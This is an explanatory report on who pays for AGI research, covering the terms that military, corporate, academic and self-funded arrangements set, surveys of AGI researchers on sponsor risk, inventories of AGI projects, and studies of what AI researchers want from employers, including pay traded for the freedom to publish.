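# Who Pays for AGI Research: Researchers' Willingness to Work Under Military, Corporate, Academic and Self-Funded Arrangements, and How the Sponsor Shapes the Work

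## The four ways of paying for AGI research and what each sponsor controls

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though the projects that aim at it define it differently. Armed forces, large companies, universities and public research agencies have all paid people to work toward it, and some researchers have funded their own work. In this report, the sponsor is whoever pays, including a researcher living on savings.

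A military agency, a company that sells AI products, or a national science foundation might pay a researcher to build a system that learns a new task from a handful of examples. She could also build it at home for two years on her own money. The technical work would be much the same in each case, but the terms would differ on whether she may publish, who owns the software, and whether somebody else can put it into a weapon.

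### How the money arrives, and who owns the result

Military money in the United States often starts with an open call. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense (DOD, or "the Pentagon", also called the Department of War since 2025), publishes calls such as its *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), and universities and companies send in proposals. A winner gets a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, which is a grant with the agency more closely involved. The money goes to the institution, which pays the researcher. Programs often run in phases, so DARPA may start with several teams and carry only some of them forward. The winning institution usually owns what it invents. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report from the audit office of Congress, explains that the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep title to inventions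 they make with federal money if they report them on time. The government keeps a permanent, royalty-free licence for its own purposes. Software that a contractor does not sell commercially falls under a separate rule, *227.7203-5 Government rights*, in DFARS, the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts. If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights. If the contractor paid part, the government may not use the software commercially for a period, nominally five years, after which its rights are also unlimited.

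A company hires the researcher and pays her a salary, often with shares or share options, so part of her wealth may depend on the firm. She also gets to use the firm's compute, the processing power for training, running and studying AI models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes how the field's centre has moved to private laboratories, which makes this access matter a great deal. The employer owns nearly everything she produces. *17.11 Copyright Interests*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treats the employer as the author of whatever an employee prepares within the scope of the job, and as its owner unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing. The employment contract usually gives the employer her inventions too. California law, as quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Whitewater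 West Industries v. Alleshouse* (2020), bars an employer from claiming what an employee invents on her own time, without its equipment or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to its business or research or results from her work for it. If the company's business is general-purpose AI, it is hard to think of an AI project she could do in her own time that would clearly fall outside that exception.

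In the academic arrangement, the university provides a post and a salary, and the professor applies for public grants to cover students and equipment. The usual civilian source in the United States is the National Science Foundation (NSF). *Funding Scientific Knowledge* (Gans and Murray, 2012) reports that the NSF at the time made about 10,000 new awards a year, lasting three years on average, and asked reviewers to judge proposals more on what they would add to knowledge than on how soon anyone could use the results. Universities generally leave the copyright in papers to the people who wrote them, but as grant recipients they can claim the patents. Because the Bayh-Dole Act covers civil and military agencies alike, the government gets a licence to a patented invention even if the professor turned down DARPA and took NSF money.

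Self-funded researchers live on savings, income from another job or donations. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 30*, the person who creates a work is ordinarily its author, so the researcher owns her code and text from the start. If volunteers contribute without a signed agreement, each may own the part they wrote. Small donations rarely come with conditions, but a donor who covers most of a project's budget can set terms much as an agency does, and can also stop paying.

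### Five things a sponsor can control

Gans and Murray treat research funding as a kind of market. Funders choose projects and attach conditions about disclosure, and scientists accept or refuse depending on their other options and how much they care about openness. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) adds that intellectual property and control rights may also influence researchers. For AGI research, it helps to separate five things a sponsor can control: the choice of problem, publication, ownership, credit, and the use of the result.

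The choice of problem covers what the researcher works on and who can change it partway through. Over years, these choices form a research agenda, the set of problems and methods that a person, laboratory or field works on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argue in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* that a university's advance commitment to give scientists creative control, letting them follow their own interests, can be indispensable for early-stage research. They describe companies as giving scientists less of this control in return for focus.

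A sponsor that controls publication controls what outsiders learn and when. It usually does this through publication review, the right to approve, delay or block a paper before it appears. Open release, which means making code, data or a model's trained parameters (its weights) available to outsiders, is a separate decision, so a company can allow a paper to be published without releasing the weights.

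Under military funding, a researcher's freedom to publish depends on whether the project counts as "fundamental research". The standard contract clause, DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without written approval, unless the information is already public or the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The term covers basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, so it is wider than basic research, which a sponsor funds for understanding rather than for a particular product or weapon. DARPA's *Fundamental Research* promises no publication restrictions on such awards, apart from national security needs and rare exceptions, but the government alone decides which projects qualify. The agency's instructions are also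 not entirely consistent. DARPA's *Public Release* exempts papers from unclassified fundamental research from review, but a few paragraphs later requires a request for all material intended for open publication. A researcher who wants to publish would do well to get written confirmation of which rules apply before she signs.

Ownership is the legal right to license, sell or withhold the result. Credit depends on whose name people attach to the result, which may not be the owner's. A company can be the legal author of a program while an employee is listed first on the paper about it. Sponsors want credit too. A notice in the Federal Register describes a rule requiring certain defence contractors to disclose government support in their publications, and a proposal that they also state the amount. Researchers get little public credit for secret work, which matters if they will need another job.

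The last kind of control is over who may use the result and for what, which the owner does not always decide. The government's licence lets it use an invention that a university owns. In some circumstances an agency can also make the owner license a federally funded invention to somebody else, although GAO's *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026) found that no agency has ever done so. Open release gives up most control over use. If a volunteer refuses military money on principle but publishes her code under a permissive licence, any military may still use it.

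The table gives the usual American terms. Individual agreements depart from them.

| Arrangement | Choice of problem | Publication | Ownership | Credit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Agency sets goals, team proposes methods | Free for fundamental research, otherwise by approval | University or company, with a government licence | Named authors, plus the agency | Owner and government |
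| Corporate | Company, which may delegate | Company decides | Company | Named authors if a paper appears | Company |
| Academic | Professor, within what grants will cover | Professor decides | University for patents, authors for papers | Named authors, plus the funder | Owner and government for patents, readers for published ideas |
| Self-funded | Researcher | Researcher decides | Researcher or contributors | Researcher or contributors | Owner, or anyone after open release |

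These arrangements are often mixed. A professor may hold a military grant or work part-time for a company, and a company may hold a military contract. Different terms can then apply to people on the same project. A company that leads a DARPA program may need approval for its papers, while a university working under it on a part that counts as fundamental research does not. A checklist from Louisiana Tech University (2019) warns staff that they may lose the fundamental research status if a sponsor bars non-US citizens from the project's data or can claim the results as a trade secret. In mixed cases, it is more useful to ask who holds each of the five controls than who the employer is.

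### Selection and steering

A sponsor can affect research through selection, which depends on who chooses to work for it and whom it chooses to fund. It can also steer the people it already funds by changing what they work on.

Selection and steering are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a professor has a small military grant for work on how machines learn language. In 2030 the agency renews the grant for work on automated planning, and from 2031 all her papers are about planning and thank the agency. This is selection if she had decided that planning was the better problem before any talk of renewal, and the agency renewed her grant because she was going that way. It is steering if she wanted to stay with language but switched because she learned the agency would now pay only for planning. The publication record would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart would take other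 evidence, such as her letters from before the renewal or what similar researchers did after the agency turned them down.

If the agency later withdraws its funding, a professor who chose planning for herself will look for another sponsor and carry on, while one who took it up for the money may well go back to language research.

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a funder can bias a whole field through selection alone, without changing anyone's mind. They assume that researchers differ in their methods, that the profession rewards productivity, and that the funder is free to choose whom to support. The funder backs researchers whose methods already suit it. With more money, those researchers publish more, gain influence and train more of the next generation, who pick up the same methods. Their historical case is heart drugs, where manufacturers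 supported researchers who already favoured a quick test of whether a drug worked, which turned out to be badly misleading. Public money does not automatically correct the bias, because an agency that rewards the most productive researchers may be rewarding those whom industry has already made productive.

Sponsors can steer research just as quietly. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) describes how tobacco companies moved research money from the health effects of smoking toward the basic science of cancer. The work was respectable, and a scientist short of funds had good reason to do it.

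Researchers and sponsors also select each other. People who cannot stand secrecy do not apply to secretive laboratories, and people with certain foreign ties may be unable to get military funding, because DARPA reviews the affiliations of key staff before it makes a fundamental research award.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers' stated and revealed preferences are both evidence of whether they would accept a sponsor. A stated preference is what people say in a survey or interview that they would do. A revealed preference is what their actual choices, such as taking, refusing or leaving a job, show about what they want.

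A researcher who says in a survey that she would never take military money loses nothing by saying so, and may think differently when her last grant runs out. Her answer also depends on what she takes "military work" to mean. She might picture a targeting system or an open-ended grant for mathematics, and a survey that leaves this vague will mix answers to different questions. But a survey can vary one thing at a time, such as the sponsor, while keeping pay and topic fixed, which real job offers hardly ever do.

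Actual choices are more convincing because people give something up to make them, but each choice means accepting a whole package. A researcher who joins a company may want the compute or the colleagues and merely put up with the publication rules. A choice also shows only which of the available offers a person preferred. A professor who accepts a defence grant after three civilian rejections has shown that she prefers it to having no grant. Staying in a job is even weaker evidence, because a researcher may stay only to avoid losing a visa or shares.

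Another problem with surveys is that most people do not answer them. If those who answer differ from those who do not on the very thing the survey measures, the result is distorted even when every answer is honest. This is called non-response bias. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 would accept military funding and 700 would not. If 20% of the opponents reply because they feel strongly, but only 5% of the willing do, the survey receives 140 replies from opponents and 15 from willing researchers. The published result would be that about 10% would accept military money, when the true figure is 30%. If the reply rates were reversed, perhaps because a defence magazine sent the survey, there would be 60 willing replies and 35 unwilling ones, and the result would be 63%.

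If a share *p* of the field is willing, and the willing reply at rate *a* and the unwilling at rate *b*, the survey will on average find a willing share of about *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). When *a* equals *b*, this equals *p*, however low both rates are. So a low response rate does not prove that a result is wrong, but it does leave room for a large error. If 900 of the 1,000 had replied, the survey would have found between 22% and 33% willing, whoever the missing hundred were. With 100 replies, it could have found anything from none to all. Sending the survey to ten times as many people does not help if the same kinds of people keep ignoring it.

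Survey researchers can compare respondents with the whole field on traits known for everyone, such as country or employer, and give more weight to underrepresented groups. This helps to the extent that those traits correlate with opinions about sponsors. It doesn't correct for differences between respondents and nonrespondents in the same group, as when one of two professors of the same age in the same department ignores the survey because the subject annoys her.

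## What AGI researchers said in 2009 about military, commercial and open-source projects

In March 2009, people who were trying to build AGI met in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. They were a small minority in AI, where most researchers worked on narrower problems. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* what 21 attendees said about when AGI would arrive, how someone might build it, and what would happen if a particular kind of sponsor achieved it first.

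Eleven of the 21 were academics: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. None of these posts was with a military agency, though some of the academics may well have had military grants.

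The three researchers who ran the survey adapted their questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, in which researchers ask a few specialists for probabilities instead of asking a large sample for opinions. According to Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, the main model was a study of how aerosols, fine particles in the air, affect the climate. Everyone at AGI-09 got the same questions plus some individual follow-ups, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Climate experts had measurements to reason from, but nobody in 2009 had seen an AGI, so the probabilities are best read as a record of how worried people were. The group also had only 21 people, so each person accounts for almost five percentage points in the results.

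### The danger from each sponsor

Goertzel and colleagues asked the respondents to imagine the first AGI that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person. It might come from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company focused on profit. For each case, the respondents estimated the chance that the outcome would be very bad for humanity (AI Impacts gives the wording as "strongly negative-to-humanity").

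Four people put the chance above 60% for all three sponsors, and only four gave the same figure for all three. The two groups may differ, since someone who answered 65%, 70% and 95% would belong to the first group but still think the sponsor mattered a good deal.

Most respondents thought the sponsor made a difference, but they disagreed about which one was the most dangerous. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) write in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that views in the 2009 survey diverged especially over open-source and military projects. An average would hide this kind of disagreement. If half of a group puts the danger at 80% for the military and 20% for open source, and the other half says the reverse, both sponsors average 50%, and the sponsor seems not to matter even though everyone in the group thought it mattered a great deal.

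Some respondents were more afraid of the AGI itself, and others of the people who would control it. If the main danger is the machine, the sponsor's caution matters most. If it is misuse, the sponsor's aims and who can stop it matter more, and armed forces and open-source projects differ greatly on both. An armed force has enemies, but its chain of command decides who may use the system, whereas an open-source project has essentially no enemies but makes the system available to everyone.

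Fitzgerald and colleagues describe later, longer arguments on this point. Ben Goertzel, one of the three who ran the survey, argued in 2017 for open-source development because large corporations tend to concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favour. He was not a neutral party, since he led OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the same year that open source could be more dangerous, because rival teams with the same code would be in a closer race. They disagree mainly about whether it is safer for a few organisations to have a powerful system or for everyone to have it, which the survey could not settle. Carl Shulman had worried in 2009 that states would destabilise international politics by competing to build AGI for military dominance.

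For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked attendees at a January 2011 conference in Oxford a related question about which type of organisation would build human-level AI first. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents rated industry, academia and the military most likely, with no statistically significant difference between the three, and generally gave open-source projects lower figures. Those who gave open source a better chance of coming first also tended to expect an extremely good outcome. The correlation was 0.64, one of three among more than a hundred that stayed significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. These respondents may have trusted open source more than other sponsors, or they may just have been optimists who liked open source. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the whole poll with great caution.

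*Poll Results on AGI*, from the online forum LessWrong, covers 74 voters, and 75% agreed that corporate or academic labs would probably build AGI before any state did. This is compatible with the Oxford answers, because if industry, academia and the military each have about the same chance of building AGI first, industry and academia together are twice as likely to do so as the military.

### What $100 billion a year would do

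The AGI-09 respondents also said how their forecasts would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typo, some of the questions said $1 billion, so not everyone was answering the same question. Their forecasts moved by only a few years. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the survey, concludes that the experts doubted the value of massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

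Several thought that so much money would slow the work down, partly because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. One respondent expected it to increase corruption in the field and the oppression of dissenting views. Many believed that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which a large budget could not produce on demand. Another respondent saw AGI as the end of a long series of tools, each used to build the next, and thought that even a crash programme would have to wait for the tools to mature.

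Many also feared the money would be misdirected. Several pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort that followed a single approach and failed. They preferred giving modest sums to many groups with different ideas. The fear about dissenting views resembles the selection effect that Holman and Bruner describe.

Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts were very likely sincere, because the respondents stood to gain from more funding. That reasoning holds only if the respondents expected to get some of the money. A researcher with a small group and an unfashionable method might reasonably expect the money from a $100 billion programme to go to large institutions and leave her worse off.

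The respondents now seem to have been wrong about the money but closer to right about the field narrowing. The largest advances since then have come mostly from companies that spent huge sums on compute, and nearly all of them relied on deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from data. It is less clear whether the money narrowed the field or researchers simply followed the results.

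### Danger and willingness

These answers don't show whether the 21 respondents would have worked for any of these sponsors. A respondent who thought a military AGI had a 70% chance of ending badly might refuse to work on it, or might join to make it safer. Another might consider the military the safest of the three and still turn down the job because he objected to weapons or wanted to publish freely. The question was also about who finishes an AGI, whereas a military offer in 2009 was more likely to be a grant for basic research. The three scenarios also left out universities, where more than half of the respondents worked.

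Later polls do not supply the missing evidence on sponsors. In *AGI-11 survey*, Mills describes an email follow-up in which 60 people from the 2011 conference answered two questions, neither of which mentioned sponsors. One was about timing, and the other was whether AGI would be good for humankind on balance. About 85% said it would. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also cites. Between 37.8% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction, but those figures are for AI in general, regardless of who builds it.

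Members of the AGI mailing list, an email forum for people interested in building AGI, ran informal polls, but none found in the list's archive asked which sponsor they would work for full time. One poll in October 2007 asked about the biggest technical gap between current AI and AGI, what would close it, and how long that would take. In November 2007, members also argued over whether venture capitalists would back a project whose last research step was still unsolved, but that discussion gives little evidence of what funding researchers would accept.

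### Counting the projects

Where AGI researchers actually worked is better evidence of what they would accept. Seth Baum, another of the three who ran the 2009 survey, later tried to list every active AGI project. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published the first list in 2017 as *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects*. Baum found 45 projects by going through the field's journal and conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and two online lists, and by running keyword searches.

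For the 2020 edition, Fitzgerald and colleagues added suggestions from readers and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, and they categorized projects using what each had published about itself. They found 72 projects active in 2020. They also found 25 more that had been active in 2017, bringing that year's total to 70.

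The table gives the original 2017 list, the enlarged list for the same year, and the 2020 list, all coded by the 2020 rules. A few projects belong to two types of institution, and many have more than one stated goal or none.

| | 2017, original list | 2017, enlarged list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with public stock | 6 | 6 | 6 |
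| Academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Some AGI code open to all | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Code on request | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Known military link | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Between 2017 and 2020, there was a net change of about seven more private companies and six fewer academic projects. The number of private companies more than tripled between the two published editions, but mostly because a better search found many small companies that Baum had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders leaving. Itamar Arel, who had run a project at the University of Tennessee, went to work for companies, and Stuart Shapiro in Buffalo retired. Arel's move is some evidence that he preferred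 corporate work, though it is uncertain what attracted him.

The counts also treat all projects alike, though some of the smallest were one person's hobby and the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Counting researchers instead of projects would therefore give very different results. The four projects classed as large in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

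### Military links

Fitzgerald and colleagues found military links for nine of the 72 projects. They counted any military funding or collaboration, even if it was for basic research or work unrelated to AGI. They relied on websites and the acknowledgements in papers, and could not tell whether 61 of the projects had a military link. They think many of these probably had none.

Military links were much more common among American academic projects. Of the 15 academic projects on the 2020 list, eight were at American universities, and six of those eight had military links. (The other two were both at Temple University.) Most of the links were grants from agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Many of these researchers evidently found such money acceptable, at least for basic research, but it is unknown how many would have preferred a civilian grant of the same size.

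Two projects had stronger ties to military applications. Cyc, a company project in Texas, had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and a company affiliated with Soar, a University of Michigan project, advertised military uses on its website. The remaining two of the nine were Chinese government projects that had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but added that their search would not have found a secret programme.

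Only two projects were definitely free of military links. The European Union, which sponsored the Human Brain Project, restricted its money to civil purposes. AERA, at Reykjavik University, openly rejected military connections, and its leader, Kristinn Thórisson, criticised military AI in an ethics policy. AERA is the only one of the 72 projects for which the inventory records an outright refusal, though others may have refused without announcing it.

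### What the projects said they were for

In both editions, companies tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity, and many of those that did were also working on AGI safety. Academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, and most showed no work on safety. In 2020, 26 of the 45 company projects stated a humanitarian goal, and 12 of the 15 academic projects stated an intellectual one. The enlarged search also found many small companies with varied goals and no visible safety work.

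Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements, and found just three projects with a stated aim of making a profit. They reasonably warn against concluding that the other companies did not want to make one. A company's website is for customers, recruits and the public, and a professor's is mostly for other professors, so each may say what its readers like to hear. Three company projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal, which is a little more informative, since investors might not like it.

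Eight of the nine projects with military links stated intellectual goals, and the ninth, Cyc, stated humanitarian ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that the goals came mainly from the projects and their host institutions, not from the militaries. That is plausible, but the militaries could still have influenced the research. They could have produced this pattern just by choosing which projects to fund, and an agency could also have steered researchers from one problem to another without changing their stated goal.

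Openness also varied by institution. Eleven of the 15 academic projects published at least some of their AGI code, compared with 14 of the 39 private companies. Five of the seven projects with no institution, the inventory's closest category to self-funded research, also did. As the 14 companies show, a project can be both open-source and commercial, although the 2009 survey treated these as separate scenarios.

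### What the lists left out

Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning unless their stated goal was to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one by one, and they would have outnumbered everything else on the list. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that if it could, the field would look substantially different from their description.

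The institute does not appear to have published a third edition. The exclusion would be much harder to defend today, because companies that rely on deep learning now lead the field. OpenAI and DeepMind were already on the 2020 list, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late to be included. Many of the other projects on the list tried to design the architecture of a mind more directly, and such work is now a small part of AGI research. The inventories are therefore a good guide to who paid for AGI research when few people took the idea seriously, but not to who pays for it now.

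## What AI PhDs want from an employer

The lists of AGI projects show where people worked, but not what attracted them. The best evidence on that comes from AI researchers in general, many of whom may never have thought of their work as AGI. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET looked for people who had written an AI dissertation at one of 20 top-ranked American universities, mostly between 2014 and 2018. It emailed the 2,325 whose addresses it found between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 completed the survey, a response rate of 11%.

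The 254 respondents resembled the whole group in where they had studied as undergraduates, which country they worked in and when they finished their PhDs, but more of them were academics. Among respondents, 54% worked in academia and 38% in the private sector, compared with 34% and 60% in CSET's earlier review of such graduates' CVs. An academic was therefore about two and a half times as likely to end up in the sample as someone at a company. Aiken and colleagues suggest that academics may be more willing to fill in surveys. Academics' addresses are also easier to find. Respondents tended to prefer the sector they were already in, so the results probably make academia look more popular than it was.

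The table gives the share who said they were likely to consider a job in each sector, and what they found most attractive about a typical job there.

| Sector | Would consider | Main attractions |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 75% | Colleagues, technical challenges, research freedom |
| Large company | 68% | Pay, compute and data |
| Small company | 44% | Growth opportunities |
| Non-profit | 34% | Social impact, colleagues |
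| Government | 31% | Social impact |

Respondents who would consider a job might not accept it, and they could say yes to every sector. The 31% for government is also weak evidence of willingness to take military money, because most government jobs are civilian and a professor with a DARPA grant counted as an academic. Fewer than one in five respondents had heard from a recruiter about a government or non-profit job, so many were rating jobs they knew little about.

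### What mattered in a job

Respondents rated nine features of a job as extremely, somewhat or not at all important. Between 64% and 70% rated each of four features extremely important: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half gave that rating to location, to salary and to having a positive social impact. Family considerations and access to compute and data ranked lowest, although a majority considered each at least somewhat important.

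Aiken and colleagues compared the sectors by asking each respondent to rate a typical job in two sectors picked at random, which gave about 100 ratings per sector. Academia did best on three of the four leading factors and was unattractive only on pay, where it still beat government and non-profits. Government came last on growth, colleagues and research freedom, and respondents liked it less than either academia or large companies on everything except social impact.

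Respondents also picked up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose where to work after their PhDs. The same four were common choices, but 63% also picked location, and social impact counted for less than it did in the ratings of future jobs. The limit of five may explain some of this, since it forced people to leave things out. But respondents may also have overstated their ideals when rating hypothetical jobs.

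Immigration status limited some respondents' options. Among foreign graduates working in the United States, 44% said immigration concerns had been important in their choice, compared with none of the US citizens, and 61% said pay had been important, compared with 41% of citizens. Citizens were more likely to consider government jobs, many of which are closed to foreigners.

### The need for compute

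The low rating for compute is the most dated result. The survey ended a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, which led much of the field to believe that larger language models were worth the cost. Before then, much respected AI research needed only modest hardware, and people tend not to rate something as important when they already have enough of it. The overrepresentation of academics in the sample may have lowered the rating further. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about access to resources and salary than those who preferred academia.

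By 2026, candidates were asking about compute in job interviews. TechSpot's *Tech hiring evolves as candidates ask for AI compute alongside pay* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer at OpenAI, who said that applicants often wanted to know how much "dedicated inference compute" they would get. Inference means running a trained model. Engineers now need it daily because AI agents write much of their code, and an engineer with a larger allowance can get more done. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gave the example of a senior engineer who earns $375,000 and uses $100,000 of inference a year, about a fifth of the combined cost.

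Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports that monthly pay for AI researchers in Israel has reached 90,000 shekels plus share options. Even there, salary was only one factor, and the choice of employer often depended on the problems on offer, what a researcher could learn from colleagues, and computing resources. The first two would have been familiar to CSET's respondents in 2019. A similar survey today would probably find that academia is weak on computing resources as well as pay.

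### The price of publishing

Ratings show that researchers want both freedom and money, but choices between job offers can show how much of one they would give up for the other. Suppose a company that keeps its research secret offers a scientist $200,000 a year, and a company that lets its staff publish offers her $170,000 for otherwise identical work. If she takes the lower offer, publishing is worth at least $30,000 a year to her. If she takes the higher one, it is worth at most that. If $160,000 is the lowest salary at which she would still choose the company that lets her publish, publishing is worth $40,000 a year to her, or 20% of the other company's salary.

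Comparing the salaries of scientists who publish with those of scientists who don't can hide how much pay scientists give up to publish, because abler scientists tend to get both more pay and more freedom. Suppose open jobs, which allow publishing, always pay the same person 20% less than closed jobs, which don't. An exceptional scientist could earn $300,000 in a closed job but takes an open one at $240,000. An average scientist could earn $120,000 in an open job but takes a closed one at $150,000. The scientist in the open job earns $90,000 more, so a comparison of their salaries might suggest that companies reward publishing. To see the discount, one has to compare the two offers each person had.

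In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowships at leading universities and medical centres, a stage when many scientists collect several job offers before accepting one. His main sample had 66 people with 164 offers between them. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the biologist could continue their existing research. Williams (2015) explains his method in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

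When Stern compared the offers each biologist had received, the open jobs paid less. Williams puts the discount at about 20%. The underlying estimate is a difference of −0.19 in the logarithm of salary, or about 17%, so a biologist with a closed offer of $200,000 could expect an open one of about $165,000. The discount remained when Stern left out universities, so low academic pay alone doesn't explain it. When he ignored who had received which offer, the open jobs appeared to pay slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

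This discount may be smaller than the value scientists place on openness, because openness can also make them more productive. A company whose staff publish and talk to outsiders may hear about discoveries sooner, and its scientists may bargain for part of the gain. In Stern's model, the pay for an open job minus the pay for a closed one is γ(φβ − α), where γ is the scientist's ability, β is how much openness adds to her output, φ is the share of that gain she can bargain for, and α is how much she values openness. If a scientist's ability is 1, openness makes her worth $40,000 more to the company, and she gets a quarter of that, her pay rises by $10,000. If she would also give up $45,000 to work openly, the open job will pay $35,000 less than the closed one, a discount $10,000 smaller than the value she places on openness.

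Stern's results could be wrong if open and closed offers differ in some other, unmeasured way that affects pay. They could also be wrong if employers made some offers less seriously than others, although he found that accepted and rejected offers looked much alike. Williams adds that scientists might accept lower pay for selfish reasons. Papers are public evidence of ability, so a young biologist may take a pay cut to publish because it will help her get her next job.

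Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein built on Stern's result to argue for creative control in early research, because a university that offers it can pay scientists less. Their example is a drug worth $10 billion that has to pass ten stages of research. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each stage has a 50% chance of success and needs a team costing $5 million. The chance of passing all ten stages is one in 1,024, so at the start the project is worth about $10 million before wages. Saving 20% on the first team's wages would save $1 million, a tenth of that value. Before the last stage, the project is worth $5 billion, so the same saving hardly matters and it makes sense to pay people whatever it takes to keep them on the task. A company that believes it is close to AGI would reason the same way.

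### Scientists who don't mind secrecy

Stern's discount is an average, and later studies found very large differences between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. The answers are only stated preferences, but they give a price for each person. Some wanted a great deal of money to give up publishing, others wanted little or nothing, and a few seemed to regard writing papers as a burden.

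A larger study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), used data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price. But over a third of those most likely to look for jobs in industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

This makes secrecy cheaper than the average suggests. Suppose that of ten equally good scientists, four don't care about publishing, three would give it up for an extra $20,000 a year, and three for an extra $80,000. The average price is $30,000, but a secretive company with four vacancies can hire the four who don't care and have a staff content with secrecy without paying any premium. It would have to pay one only to hire more than four, and would have to offer the full $80,000 to hire all ten.

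In reality the ten would not be equally good. Both studies found that scientists who were more able, or at least thought they were, put a higher price on publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded in *The Price of Silence* that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists unless they let them publish. That conclusion has not held up well in AI, where the leading companies keep the details of their best models secret and still employ many of the most accomplished people in the field. They may have recruited these people by paying the premium, and they also have compute that an open laboratory could not match.

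Scientists will also accept less money for benefits besides publishing. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* summarises a later study that Sauermann co-wrote, in which high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms. The graduates at start-ups valued autonomy and the chance to work on the newest technology.

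### Meta's offers

In 2025 AI researchers received job offers far larger than anything in these studies. Meta had fallen behind in AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached many candidates for a new laboratory to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than people. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) quoted the investor Deedy Das, who had heard from several of them that offers started at $2 million a year and exceeded $10 million for people at the leading laboratories. A few weeks later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) repeated a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years.

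The exact sums are doubtful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was trying to keep those people and had reason to make Meta look desperate. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and thought them cheap for what a company could gain. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, counted at least 16 scientists and engineers Meta had hired. Ten came from OpenAI, and none of those ten had been offered $300 million.

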